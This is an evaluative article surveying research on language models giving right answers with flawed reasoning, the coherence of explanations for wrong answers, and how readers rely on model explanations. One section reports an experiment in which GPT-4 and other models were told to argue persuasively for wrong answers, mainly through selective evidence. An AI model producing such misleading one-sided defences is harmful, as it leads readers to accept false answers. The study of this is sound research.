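A model can be right for the wrong reasons by guessing, by making two errors that cancel out, or by badly justifying an answer it has learned. Someone has to read the reasoning to find these cases.

### Twelve puzzles from psychology

*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on 12 puzzles that psychologists had used to expose errors in human reasoning. One was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, but many people think it makes no difference.

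Each model attempted each puzzle ten times, and the researchers judged the reasoning separately from the answer. The table below converts their reported proportions into counts out of 120 responses per model. It omits responses that gave no answer, which mainly affects the largest Llama 2 model, where there were 50.

| Model | Right answers | Right, with illogical reasoning | Wrong answers | Wrong, with correct reasoning |
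|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 14 (14%) | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 12 (15%) | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Bard | 71 | 28 (39%) | 49 | 16 (33%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 5 (13%) | 79 | 4 (5%) |
| Llama 2 13b | 29 | 23 (79%) | 88 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7b | 26 | 23 (88%) | 93 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70b | 24 | 6 (25%) | 46 | 6 (13%) |

In the cases in the last column, the model's reasoning supported a different answer from the one it gave. In one puzzle about which letters to turn over to test a rule, Bard correctly concluded that it needed letters 3 and 4, but then answered with only letter 4.

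Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also labeled responses as "human-like" or not. A right answer counted as human-like only if its reasoning was logical, and a wrong answer only if it matched the error that psychologists had documented for that puzzle. This makes every right answer with bad reasoning "non-human-like" by definition, so we can't use the label to learn whether people give such answers too. The researchers relied on published studies of human behavior and did not test any new participants.

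The percentages are also less reliable than 120 responses per model would suggest. On one puzzle, the "high school problem", GPT-4 gave the right answer with illogical reasoning all ten times. That puzzle accounts for 10 of its 14 cases, and for 10 of Claude 2's 12. Without it, GPT-4's rate falls from 14 to 5 percent and Claude 2's from 15 to 3 percent. Two other puzzles account for 18 of Bard's 28 cases. Repeating a question ten times shows how consistent a model is, but is weak evidence of how it would do on other questions.

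All seven models are now obsolete. Nobody appears to have graded current models' reasoning on the same puzzles in this way.

### Guessing first and reasoning afterwards

The format of a question can also lead models to right answers with bad reasons. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, presented 300 school mathematics problems and 300 deduction puzzles in several formats each. A model might have to work out the answer, choose it from a list, or decide whether a proposed answer was true. The team graded the reasoning of five models by hand and accepted it only if every step was correct.

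The clearest case was Gemma 7B, a small Google model. When the proposed answer to a mathematics problem was true, Gemma chose correctly 98 percent of the time, but its reasoning was correct only 57 percent of the time. When the proposed answer was false, it chose correctly 10 percent of the time, because it answered "true" to almost everything.

These figures give a minimum for how often it was right for the wrong reasons. Even if all the correct reasoning accompanied right answers, 41 of every 98 right answers, or 42 percent, had faulty reasoning. The same calculation gives at least 69 percent for Gemma on the deduction puzzles with a true proposed answer. GPT-4o is a much stronger model, and its two scores on mathematics were within about five points of each other. But on deduction puzzles with a false proposed answer, at least 30 percent of its right answers had faulty reasoning.

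Song and colleagues noticed that the models often wrote "true" or "false" before working through the problem, so the reasoning was an after-the-fact explanation. They tried adding an instruction to solve the problem first, but it did not reliably fix this. It cut the gap between Gemma's scores on true and false proposed answers from 88 points to 13 with one wording of the mathematics questions, but only from 70 points to 60 with another.

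Multiple-choice questions produced the opposite mismatch, in which models reasoned correctly but chose the wrong answer. When the correct option was always "Something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80 percent of the mathematics problems but chose the correct option on only 17 percent. At least three quarters of its wrong answers therefore came with correct reasoning. In such cases, models often picked the listed number closest to the one they had calculated.

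Song and colleagues ran their tests in late 2024. Current models usually write a reasoning trace before they answer, which should make this kind of guessing less common, but the study did not include any of them.

### Small models and the 0.8 threshold

Models that write their reasoning before their answer can still reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, collected 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models on mathematics problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. The traces were flawed for 50 percent of Mistral-7B's right answers, 55 percent of Llama-3-8B's and 69 percent of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

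These figures depend on what Advani calls the Reasoning Integrity Score. A judge gives each step of a trace 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly flawed and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average over the steps, and a trace counts as flawed if it scores below 0.8.

Under this rule, a four-step trace with one wrong step scores 0.75 and is flawed, while a five-step trace with one wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes. One wrong step would make a trace of up to three steps flawed if the threshold were 0.7, and a trace of up to nine steps if it were 0.9. Advani tried thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best compromise between missed flaws and false alarms, but reports the rate of flawed traces only for 0.8. If most traces have only a few steps, another threshold could change that rate greatly.

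Averaging can also hide serious errors. A ten-step trace with one fatal mistake scores 0.9 and passes, a weakness that Advani acknowledges.

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how language models judged the steps. In the main text, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash decided by majority vote. Their agreement on 500 steps was 0.657, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The appendix instead lists DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and its judging prompt allows only yes or no, not half marks. The prompt also asks whether a reference text fully supports the step, so a judge could reject a correct step that follows a different approach from the reference.

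Advani classified 1,000 flawed steps by hand. When the models had no extra help, about 60 percent of the errors were miscalculations or misapplied facts, 25 percent were invented information and 14 percent were invalid inferences. Small models from 2024 clearly make many mistakes on the way to right answers, but "half to two thirds" is too precise an estimate of how often, because the figure depends heavily on the threshold and the judges.

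### From final answers to full solutions in mathematics

Mathematics is a better place to look for bad reasons, because experts usually agree on whether a proof works. In early 2025 the leading models did well on competitions that require only a numerical answer and badly on ones that require a proof. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had experts grade models' full solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. No model scored above 30 percent, and most scored below 5 percent. Later that year, *MathArena* (2025) found that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the top 1 percent of human participants across its competitions, but models scored below 40 percent on proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

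These comparisons use different problems for answers and proofs, and the proof problems may be harder. Counting right answers with wrong reasons requires grading the answer and the reasoning on the same problem, as *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) did. Grok 3 mini got 71.5 percent of the answers right, but only 6 percent of its solutions were correct when the steps were graded too. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5 and 8 percent. So 92 percent of Grok 3 mini's right answers and 87 percent of o1's had faulty solutions.

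*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap that varied widely between models. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in national IMO selection, graded more than 5,000 proofs. One part of the collection contains only solutions with the right final answer, which the judges checked for a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores on final answers, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent. Only 59.5 percent of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Depending on how one reads these figures, between 30 and 40 percent of o3's right answers had an invalid proof.

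The judges agreed with each other on 90.4 percent of the proofs that two of them graded. If each judge is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

This gives an error rate of about 5 percent, which hardly matters for o3 but matters a lot for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If judges wrongly reject 5 percent of valid proofs and wrongly accept 5 percent of invalid ones, a true rate of about 3 percent would produce an observed rate of 8 percent. Human grading was already close to the limit of what it could measure with the best models of 2025.

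Scores on full proofs rose quickly in 2026. Enterprise DNA reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95 percent on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 47 percent. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that the Chinese company's dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, where the best models had scored 35 a year earlier. A perfect score on proofs rules out unsound reasoning, at least on those six problems. Research mathematics was harder. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second First Proof test in June.

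A jury of three models graded the USA Olympiad solutions, and such juries can be too generous. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 IMO and received 30 of 42 points from the official graders, one above the gold medal cutoff. Two separate sets of model graders had credited its proofs for problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven. Both sets of model graders had made the same mistake, so adding more model graders might not have helped.

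### Proofs that a computer can check

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a model writes a formal proof in code and a computer checks that every step follows. A proof that passes can't reach its conclusion through an invalid argument. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and any explanation the model adds in ordinary language could be wrong.

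In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) test models on final-answer questions and on proofs in Lean, using results from recent research papers. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol got 91.5 percent of the final answers right but proved only 35.8 percent of the theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 got 82.1 percent of the final answers right and proved 47.2 percent of the theorems. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure the share of right answers with bad reasons, because the two tests use different problems and a model may find a valid argument that it can't turn into Lean code.

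The newest models also differ from those of 2025 in how they present failure. In the 2025 proof collection, models admitted failing to solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those admissions. On the August 2026 edition of the final-answer test, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers and presented every one as a guess. In a companion test, the researchers asked it to prove statements known to be false. It never claimed a proof in its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not find a proof in the other 91.

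This is strong evidence that the best models have become more candid about wrong answers. It is weaker evidence about right answers, because the final-answer test does not grade the derivation, and Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that such questions allow shortcuts and guesses. A researcher could find out how often models are right for the wrong reasons by grading the derivations behind the right answers, as the 2025 judges did for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

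The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve 79 very hard problems in numbered steps. The models gave 154 right answers, of which 24 (16 percent) contained at least one false step. But in 22 of those 24, the false step did not undermine the answer. Eight were in passages that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the result. Only two right answers, about 1 percent, depended on a bad argument. The lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24, so the exact split is uncertain, but a few doubtful labels could not explain the difference between 16 and 1 percent.

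*Reasoning Jury* (2026) found a similar difference with an open model, Nemotron 3 Super, on the problems of a 2026 mathematics competition. A jury of models looked for defects in each trace. Traces that reached the right answer averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while traces with wrong answers averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. So at most 17 percent of the traces with right answers had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had several.

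### Why do the rates differ so much?

The estimates run from about 1 percent to more than 90.

| Study | Models | What counts as a flaw | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* | Grok 3 mini, o1 | solution fails when the grading includes its steps | 92%, 87% |
| Advani | three small models | average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | invalid proof | 30–40%, about 8% |
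| Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi | Bard, GPT-4 | illogical reasoning | 39%, 14% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | three leading models of 2026 | any false step | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | the same three | false step that the answer depends on | 1% |

The last two rows describe the same solutions, so the definition of a flaw alone can change the rate by a factor of twelve. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an even broader definition, counting missing and redundant steps as flaws along with false ones. But Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a step as false merely because the model left out its justification.

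Suppose a model solves an equation by trying numbers until one works. If every statement it makes is true, Yeadon and colleagues would find no error. But *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids this method, along with extending a pattern from small cases without proof. Its standard is whether the model derived the answer as an expert should in an exam. That standard is reasonable for students, but a model can fail it without any false reasoning.

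Measured rates also depend on the grader. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared an automatic grader's scores with those of experts. The grader scored at least 10.8 percent of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2 percent more than a point too low. It tended to accept proofs that looked complete because they had the expected sections and lemmas, even when the argument failed. The grader ran on o3, and its error rate was highest, at 28.9 percent, on proofs that o3 had written.

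A model's grade for a proof can depend more on its grading instructions than on the proof. In one case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), human graders gave a faulty proof 2 points out of 7. A small model gave the proof an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts without a marking scheme, but 7 every time with one, because the proof was similar enough to the correct one to match the scheme. Larger models did not have this weakness.

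Tasks differ in how easily a model can find the answer without a valid argument. This is easiest on true-or-false questions, but a plausible guess can also be enough on an inequality problem that asks only for a final answer. When the answer is a proof, a model with poor reasoning can be marked right only if the grader makes a mistake. A high rate of right answers with poor reasons on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another.

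Even on the same problems, with the same judges and the same definition, models differ in how often they reach right answers with bad reasons. The most convincing evidence is the comparison of o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had similar scores on final answers. The rate for o3 was several times as high. If such answers came only from guessing, the two models should have had similar rates.

An experiment by Ling and colleagues also suggests that guessing is only part of the explanation. They gave four models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, the correct answers in advance, which should have helped if bad reasoning came from not knowing the answer. The models' ability to find faulty steps in someone else's reasoning did not change significantly in 11 of 12 comparisons. Their own reasoning traces improved on one of four question sets and did not improve consistently on the other three.

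## Are explanations of wrong answers incoherent, and can a reader tell?

If models explained their wrong answers incoherently, readers could catch errors without knowing the subject. In the study of GPT-4's emotional intelligence, four of the six wrong answers had meaningless explanations, but the other two had explicit logic. Larger studies give clearer evidence, as long as we distinguish false explanations from incoherent ones.

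### False or incoherent?

A reader needs to know some physics to reject the false claim that heavy things always heat up faster. But anyone reading carefully can reject an explanation that says two spoons are equally long and also that one is shorter. A careful reader can also notice when the reasoning supports a different answer from the one given, as it did in about a third of Claude 2's wrong answers to the psychology puzzles.

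People can recognize coherent but mistaken reasoning quite reliably. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) reports a test in which two people and a model judged whether 1,000 deliberately corrupted reasoning traces were coherent. A trace counted as coherent if it was a recognizable attempt to solve the question, even with wrong numbers or faulty logic, and as incoherent only if it was unreadable, unrelated to the question or gibberish. The two people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, which is close to perfect agreement. All three annotators agreed on 925 traces and judged three quarters of those coherent.

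This definition is lenient, because a trace can contradict itself and still be a recognizable attempt. Other researchers use different standards, so their rates of incoherence are not directly comparable.

### Faulty steps on medical exams

The best evidence that errors show up in the text comes from an early model, InstructGPT. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) had it reason step by step through US medical licensing exam questions before answering. One of the researchers, a medical expert, read 50 of the reasoning traces and noted which of six patterns appeared in each.

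| Pattern | Right answers (16 traces) | Wrong answers (34 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 |
| Correct reading of the question | 16 | 29 |
| Faulty reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| Wrong or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Misreading of the question | 1 | 17 |

Faulty steps appeared in 12 percent of the traces for right answers and 86 percent (the article's rounding) of those for wrong ones. A split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in a million times. A wrong answer followed in 29 of the 31 traces with a faulty step, compared with 5 of the 19 without one.

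These figures mostly reflect false statements rather than incoherence, though, and it took a medical expert to find the faults. They also partly follow from logic, because reasoning that supports a wrong answer cannot be sound. Liévin and colleagues do not mention hiding the answer key, so knowing that an answer was wrong may have led the expert to find more faults in some traces.

The finding closest to incoherence is that 47 percent of InstructGPT's traces for wrong answers were inconclusive, meaning that the model could not narrow the options to one. A reader with no medical training could notice this. But Liévin and colleagues do not report how many traces for right answers were inconclusive, so we can't tell how well this sign distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. An inconclusive trace can also be coherent, like the notes of a doctor who can't decide between two diagnoses.

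Faulty reasoning is not always linked to wrong answers either. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) cites experiments with models trained on mazes, where a program can check every step, and the validity of a reasoning trace did not correlate with whether the final answer was right.

GPT-4's mistakes on the same medical exam were harder to spot. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024) collected its answers to 5,072 questions and its reasons for choosing one option and rejecting the rest. It got 919 wrong. Forty-four medical experts classified the errors in 300 of these and labelled a substantial portion "reasonable response by GPT-4". In one example, a pregnant woman has a painful, swollen lower leg with a tender cord under the skin. The answer key gives superficial thrombophlebitis, but GPT-4 chose deep vein thrombosis. Both conditions involve a clot in a vein, so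 an explanation of either can cite the same pain and swelling.

### What "logical error" meant in an Italian entrance test

*Comparative accuracy of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini* (Rossettini, Rodeghiero and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to provide strong evidence that wrong answers come with illogical explanations. In September 2023, the researchers gave the three chatbots 820 multiple-choice questions from 13 years of the Italian entrance test for healthcare degrees. They then classified the text of each response for "narrative coherence".

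| Type of error | ChatGPT-4 | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical error | 40 | 66 | 233 |
| Information error | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Statistical error | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| All errors | 45 | 83 | 234 |

Logical errors make up 339 of the 362 errors, or 94 percent. Rossettini and colleagues used "logical error" for any response that identified the relevant information but failed to turn it into the right answer, so the label covers fluent, orderly arguments for the wrong option as well as garbled ones. The other two labels, "information error" for missing a key fact and "statistical error" for a slip in arithmetic, don't describe incoherence either.

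The researchers also used different categories for right answers, such as "logical reasoning" for a response that clearly showed its logic. No category applied to both right and wrong answers, so the study can't show whether wrong answers came with less coherent explanations. The two coders judged that the chatbots seldom went wrong by overlooking a key fact.

### An economics exam with a misleading passage

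The largest test of coherence with recent models is the field experiment in *Wrong and More Confident*. Piyush Akimitsu, an economist, assembled 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. A second version of each problem added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The 38 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered every version five times with a request for a complete explanation and five times without.

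A judge model, Grok 4.3, compared each explained response with a reference solution. It marked yes or no for whether the final answer was right, whether there was an explanation, whether the reasoning was correct, and whether the response was coherent, meaning that the final answer followed from the reasoning shown.

A separate measure, consistency, compared the five attempts at the same problem. If the final answer changed *a* times, the score was (5 − *a*)/5. A model that gave the same answer every time scored 1, whether the answer was right or wrong, and a model that changed its answer once scored 0.8.

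| When asked to explain | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Explanation present | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Coherent | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Consistency score | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The passage lowered the models' accuracy by about 13 points and their correct reasoning by about 12. The other three measures changed little, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

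Akimitsu does not report coherence separately for right and wrong answers, but the table lets us calculate the minimum share of wrong answers that were coherent. With the passage, 50.9 percent of answers were wrong and 15.4 percent of responses were incoherent. Even if every incoherent response had a wrong answer, the remaining 35.5 points of wrong answers, about 70 percent of the errors, would be coherent. Without the passage, the minimum is 63 percent. A reader who looked only for answers that didn't follow from the reasoning would therefore have missed most of the errors in both cases.

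The additional errors strengthen the case. If only wrong answers were ever incoherent, then 37 percent of wrong answers were incoherent without the passage (14.1 of 37.8 percentage points). At that rate, the 13 points of new errors would have raised incoherence by almost 5 points. It rose by 1.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6. So either some right answers were incoherent too, or the errors that the passage caused were incoherent less often than the others.

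Models often explained their answers even when the prompt did not ask them to. Grok 4.3 rated the reasoning correct in 56 percent of these 13,095 unrequested explanations and rated 93 percent of them coherent. Since only 7 percent were incoherent, at least 84 percent of the explanations with incorrect reasoning were coherent (37 of 44 percentage points).

These figures depend on a model's judgment of coherence. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with Grok 4.3 on whether the final answer was right in 97.6 percent of the responses that both marked, but that figure doesn't cover coherence. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning easily sways weak judges into accepting wrong answers, and that high-quality but misleading reasoning can fool strong ones. The definition of coherence is also narrow, since an explanation could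 contradict itself halfway through and still pass if the answer followed from its last few lines.

Asking a model the same question again would expose some errors that can't be seen from a single explanation, but the passage hardly made this easier. When it was present, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often, while models with no reasoning mode changed theirs slightly less often and so tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Both shifts were under two points on the consistency scale. The evidence for "more confident" in the title is weaker. Models rated problems as easier by 0.18 points out of 10 when the passage was present (p = 0.07).

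### Defending a wrong answer on request

Models can also write coherent explanations for wrong answers that someone else has chosen. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 commonsense questions and picked the second-best answer to each. They told GPT-4 and other models to convince an audience that this answer was "definitely correct" and not to acknowledge that any other was possible. Online workers rated from 1 to 5 how convincing each answer was, before and after reading the explanation.

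The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT's. All three increases were statistically significant, but the last two were tiny. The ratings before any explanation should have been about the same for all three models because the questions and answers were the same, but they differed by up to 0.78 points, more than any of the three increases.

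The fluency ratings are more relevant to coherence, because the workers had to mark an explanation down if its sentences didn't fit together. GPT-4's explanations of wrong answers averaged 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and 4.68 for factual correctness. The explanations misled mainly by leaving things out. Ajwani and colleagues had another model look for persuasive techniques, and it found selective evidence in 79% of these explanations and logical fallacies in only 11%.

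Many of the "wrong" answers were nearly right, which made them easier to defend. For example, one question asks what the government sometimes has too much of, and ChatGPT had to argue for "trouble". Before readers saw any argument, they rated the answers GPT-4 defended about 3 on average, meaning that another answer was comparable and both were acceptable.

Defending a wrong answer on request also differs from making a mistake. When the prompt specifies the conclusion, a model that knows the right answer can still select facts that favor the wrong one. A model that makes its own mistake may be missing a fact or have lost track of a calculation, and its explanation may show this, as InstructGPT's undecided traces did. The experiment shows that a wrong answer can have a coherent explanation, but it doesn't measure how often a model's own errors have one.

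The results come from explanations written after the answer was fixed, so they are more relevant to after-the-fact explanations than to reasoning traces. But ordinary users don't forbid the model to change its answer, so it can correct a mistake in its explanation.

### What readers do with explanations

In a preregistered experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with the response of a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct.

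When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 78 percent and with wrong answers from 78 to 83 percent. Even without explanations, people agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Half of Theta's answers were right, and across all the questions the explanations raised people's accuracy from about 44 to 48 percent. But they did so by making people more willing to agree, which lowered accuracy from 22 to 17 percent on the questions Theta got wrong.

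Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 explanations of right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which make the share about half. People accepted the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it didn't.

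Readers do treat incoherence as a warning, but not nearly often enough. The explanations were under 180 words long and needed no special knowledge, yet seven times out of ten, people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because it comes from only three explanations, and people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. The 3-to-0 split is also weak evidence that contradictions are more common with wrong answers, since chance would put all three on the same side about 22 percent of the time.

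Links to sources worked better than explanations. When an answer had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers to 73 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78 to 68 percent. The links would probably have helped more if more people had used them, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found that explanations can help readers reject wrong answers. It gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Students who saw only its answers corrected 27.5 percent of the wrong ones by picking the right option instead. Those who also saw its explanations corrected 47.5 percent. They also agreed with 89 percent of its right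 answers, compared with 62.5 percent for students who saw only the answers.

Each group had 20 students who each responded to four wrong answers, so these recovery rates are 22 and 38 out of 80. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.01, though it wrongly treats each student's four responses as independent. The article reports the same test statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, so one is probably a copying error. All the students also saw the same four wrong answers, and a different four might have been harder to catch.

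The results differ from those of Kim and colleagues, perhaps because the explanations covered different things. For the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 wrote one or two sentences about every option, so students could compare its case for the wrong answer with its comments on the right one. The explanations in the earlier experiment defended a single answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared both kinds of explanation directly. They showed high school graduates science and mathematics exam problems too hard for them to solve, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong.

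| Study | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| | Answer and a defence of it | 78% | 17% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| | Answer and a defence of it | 75% | 42% |
| | Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| | Answer and comments on every option | 89% | 47.5% |

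The LSAT study's figures for wrong answers count only students who also found the right option. In each comparison, one-sided defences made people accept more right and wrong answers, while explanations that discussed the alternatives helped people judge both. Cohen and colleagues also ran a visual puzzle study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained only its preferred choice. Recovery with these explanations was 16.2 percent, the lowest of the four kinds of AI support they compared, although the differences fell just short of statistical significance.

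The pattern is suggestive, but the experiments differ in many other ways, and Palod and colleagues had only 25 people in each condition. They conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their accuracy figures are less clear-cut. People who read DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, the same as people who read the arguments for and against. The trace readers accepted more of the right answers (76 percent) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (45 percent).

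### Why readers miss flaws

Readers check less carefully when they agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's verdict trusted it more and noticed fewer errors in its reasoning. They had the most trouble detecting omissions. This is a particular problem with explanations like those GPT-4 wrote on request, because they relied on selective evidence and contained few false statements.

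Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) felt overloaded when checking long reasoning traces, and struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or tried several routes. Some looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble, and others noticed abrupt jumps between steps. Several gave up on judging the reasoning from the text alone and searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

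People also misjudge which formats help them find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Participants reported errors in correct reasoning most often with the formats they rated best for checking. Plain step-by-step text, the least structured format, gave the best results overall. A tidy layout may make readers more confident that they can find errors without making them better at finding them.

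### Length as a clue

Wrong answers tend to come with longer outputs. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. In a selection of the reasoning models, most generated more tokens on questions they got wrong, regardless of size or developer.

The errors seem more likely to come from hard questions, which also lead to longer traces, than from the length itself. When Warner and colleagues set OpenAI's gpt-oss models to reason for longer, the models' scores improved. In a few models, the limit of 32,000 tokens per response may explain part of the link between length and errors. MiroThinker 1.5 reached the limit 13 percent of the time, and a model that reaches it before answering gets no credit.

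Most of this extra text is in the reasoning trace, which users of the leading chatbots seldom see. In the explanations they see, the difference can be very small. In the study by Roy and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations averaged 268 words for wrong answers and, as their figures imply, about 256 for right ones. Lengths varied so much that, assuming a normal distribution, a randomly chosen explanation of a wrong answer would be longer than one of a right answer only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

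Software can combine several weak clues of this kind. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a method that has a model answer the same question several times and examines how each trace develops. Correct traces tend to "settle", and separate attempts tend to end in similar vocabulary. The method uses signs that a single trace is locally unresolved, which are weak but useful, and also checks whether the attempts converge, which a person reading only one explanation can't do.

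### How good a warning sign is incoherence?

Incoherence was probably most useful as a sign of a wrong answer with models like InstructGPT, whose traces for wrong answers were inconclusive almost half the time. In the economics experiment, which used models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, a reader could have caught at most about a third of the errors by looking for answers that didn't follow from the reasoning. Nobody appears to have measured incoherence separately for right and wrong answers in any model released since then.

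A contradiction is still a good reason to doubt an answer. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and writes incoherent explanations for 30 percent of its wrong answers and 2 percent of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 48 would have incoherent explanations, and 30 of those would be wrong, so finding a contradiction would raise the chance of an error from 10 percent to 63 percent. But 70 of the 952 answers with coherent explanations would also be wrong, so finding no contradiction would lower the chance of an error only to about 7 percent.

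## Do people also give right answers that they cannot explain?

Vzorin and colleagues suspect that people's explanations can fail to match their answers in the same way as GPT-4's did. If so, the mismatch is not peculiar to language models. They prefer to call GPT-4's pattern a similarity between the model and people, because some of them had seen such responses in a study of how children understand other people's minds, though they note that it could also be read as a difference.

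### The comparison with children

Vzorin and colleagues match each of their four categories with a level of understanding in a child. Sergienko, Ulanova and Lebedeva (2020) describe the children in *Модель психического* ("model of the mental"). The title is their term for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want, believe and feel.

| GPT-4's explanation | Matching level in a child |
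|---|---|
| Meaningless sentences | The child misunderstands the task and answers wrongly. |
| Relation declaration | The child partly understands the task. |
| Implicit logic | The child understands intuitively but does not explain cause and effect. |
| Explicit logic | The child understands fully and explains the cause. |

They give no counts from the children, and the mapping also weakens the comparison. On the children's scale, answers and explanations improve together, from wrong answers at the bottom to full understanding with clear explanations at the top. GPT-4's two wrong answers with explicit logic and five right answers with meaningless explanations don't fit anywhere on that scale, yet these seven cases are the only basis for saying that its answers and explanations did not match.

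The scores on the monograph's main test also can't show what kinds of explanation children give for wrong answers. In one of its 20 tasks, a girl called Lena hopes to get a rabbit for New Year. Her parents give her a book she does not want, and she tells them it is just what she wanted. The researcher asks the child whether Lena told the truth and why she said it. A wrong answer scores 0, a right answer without an explanation scores 1, and a right answer with an explanation scores 2. A child who thinks Lena told the truth therefore gets 0 whether the reason is gibberish or a careful argument. Most of the other tasks that ask for a reason use the same scale.

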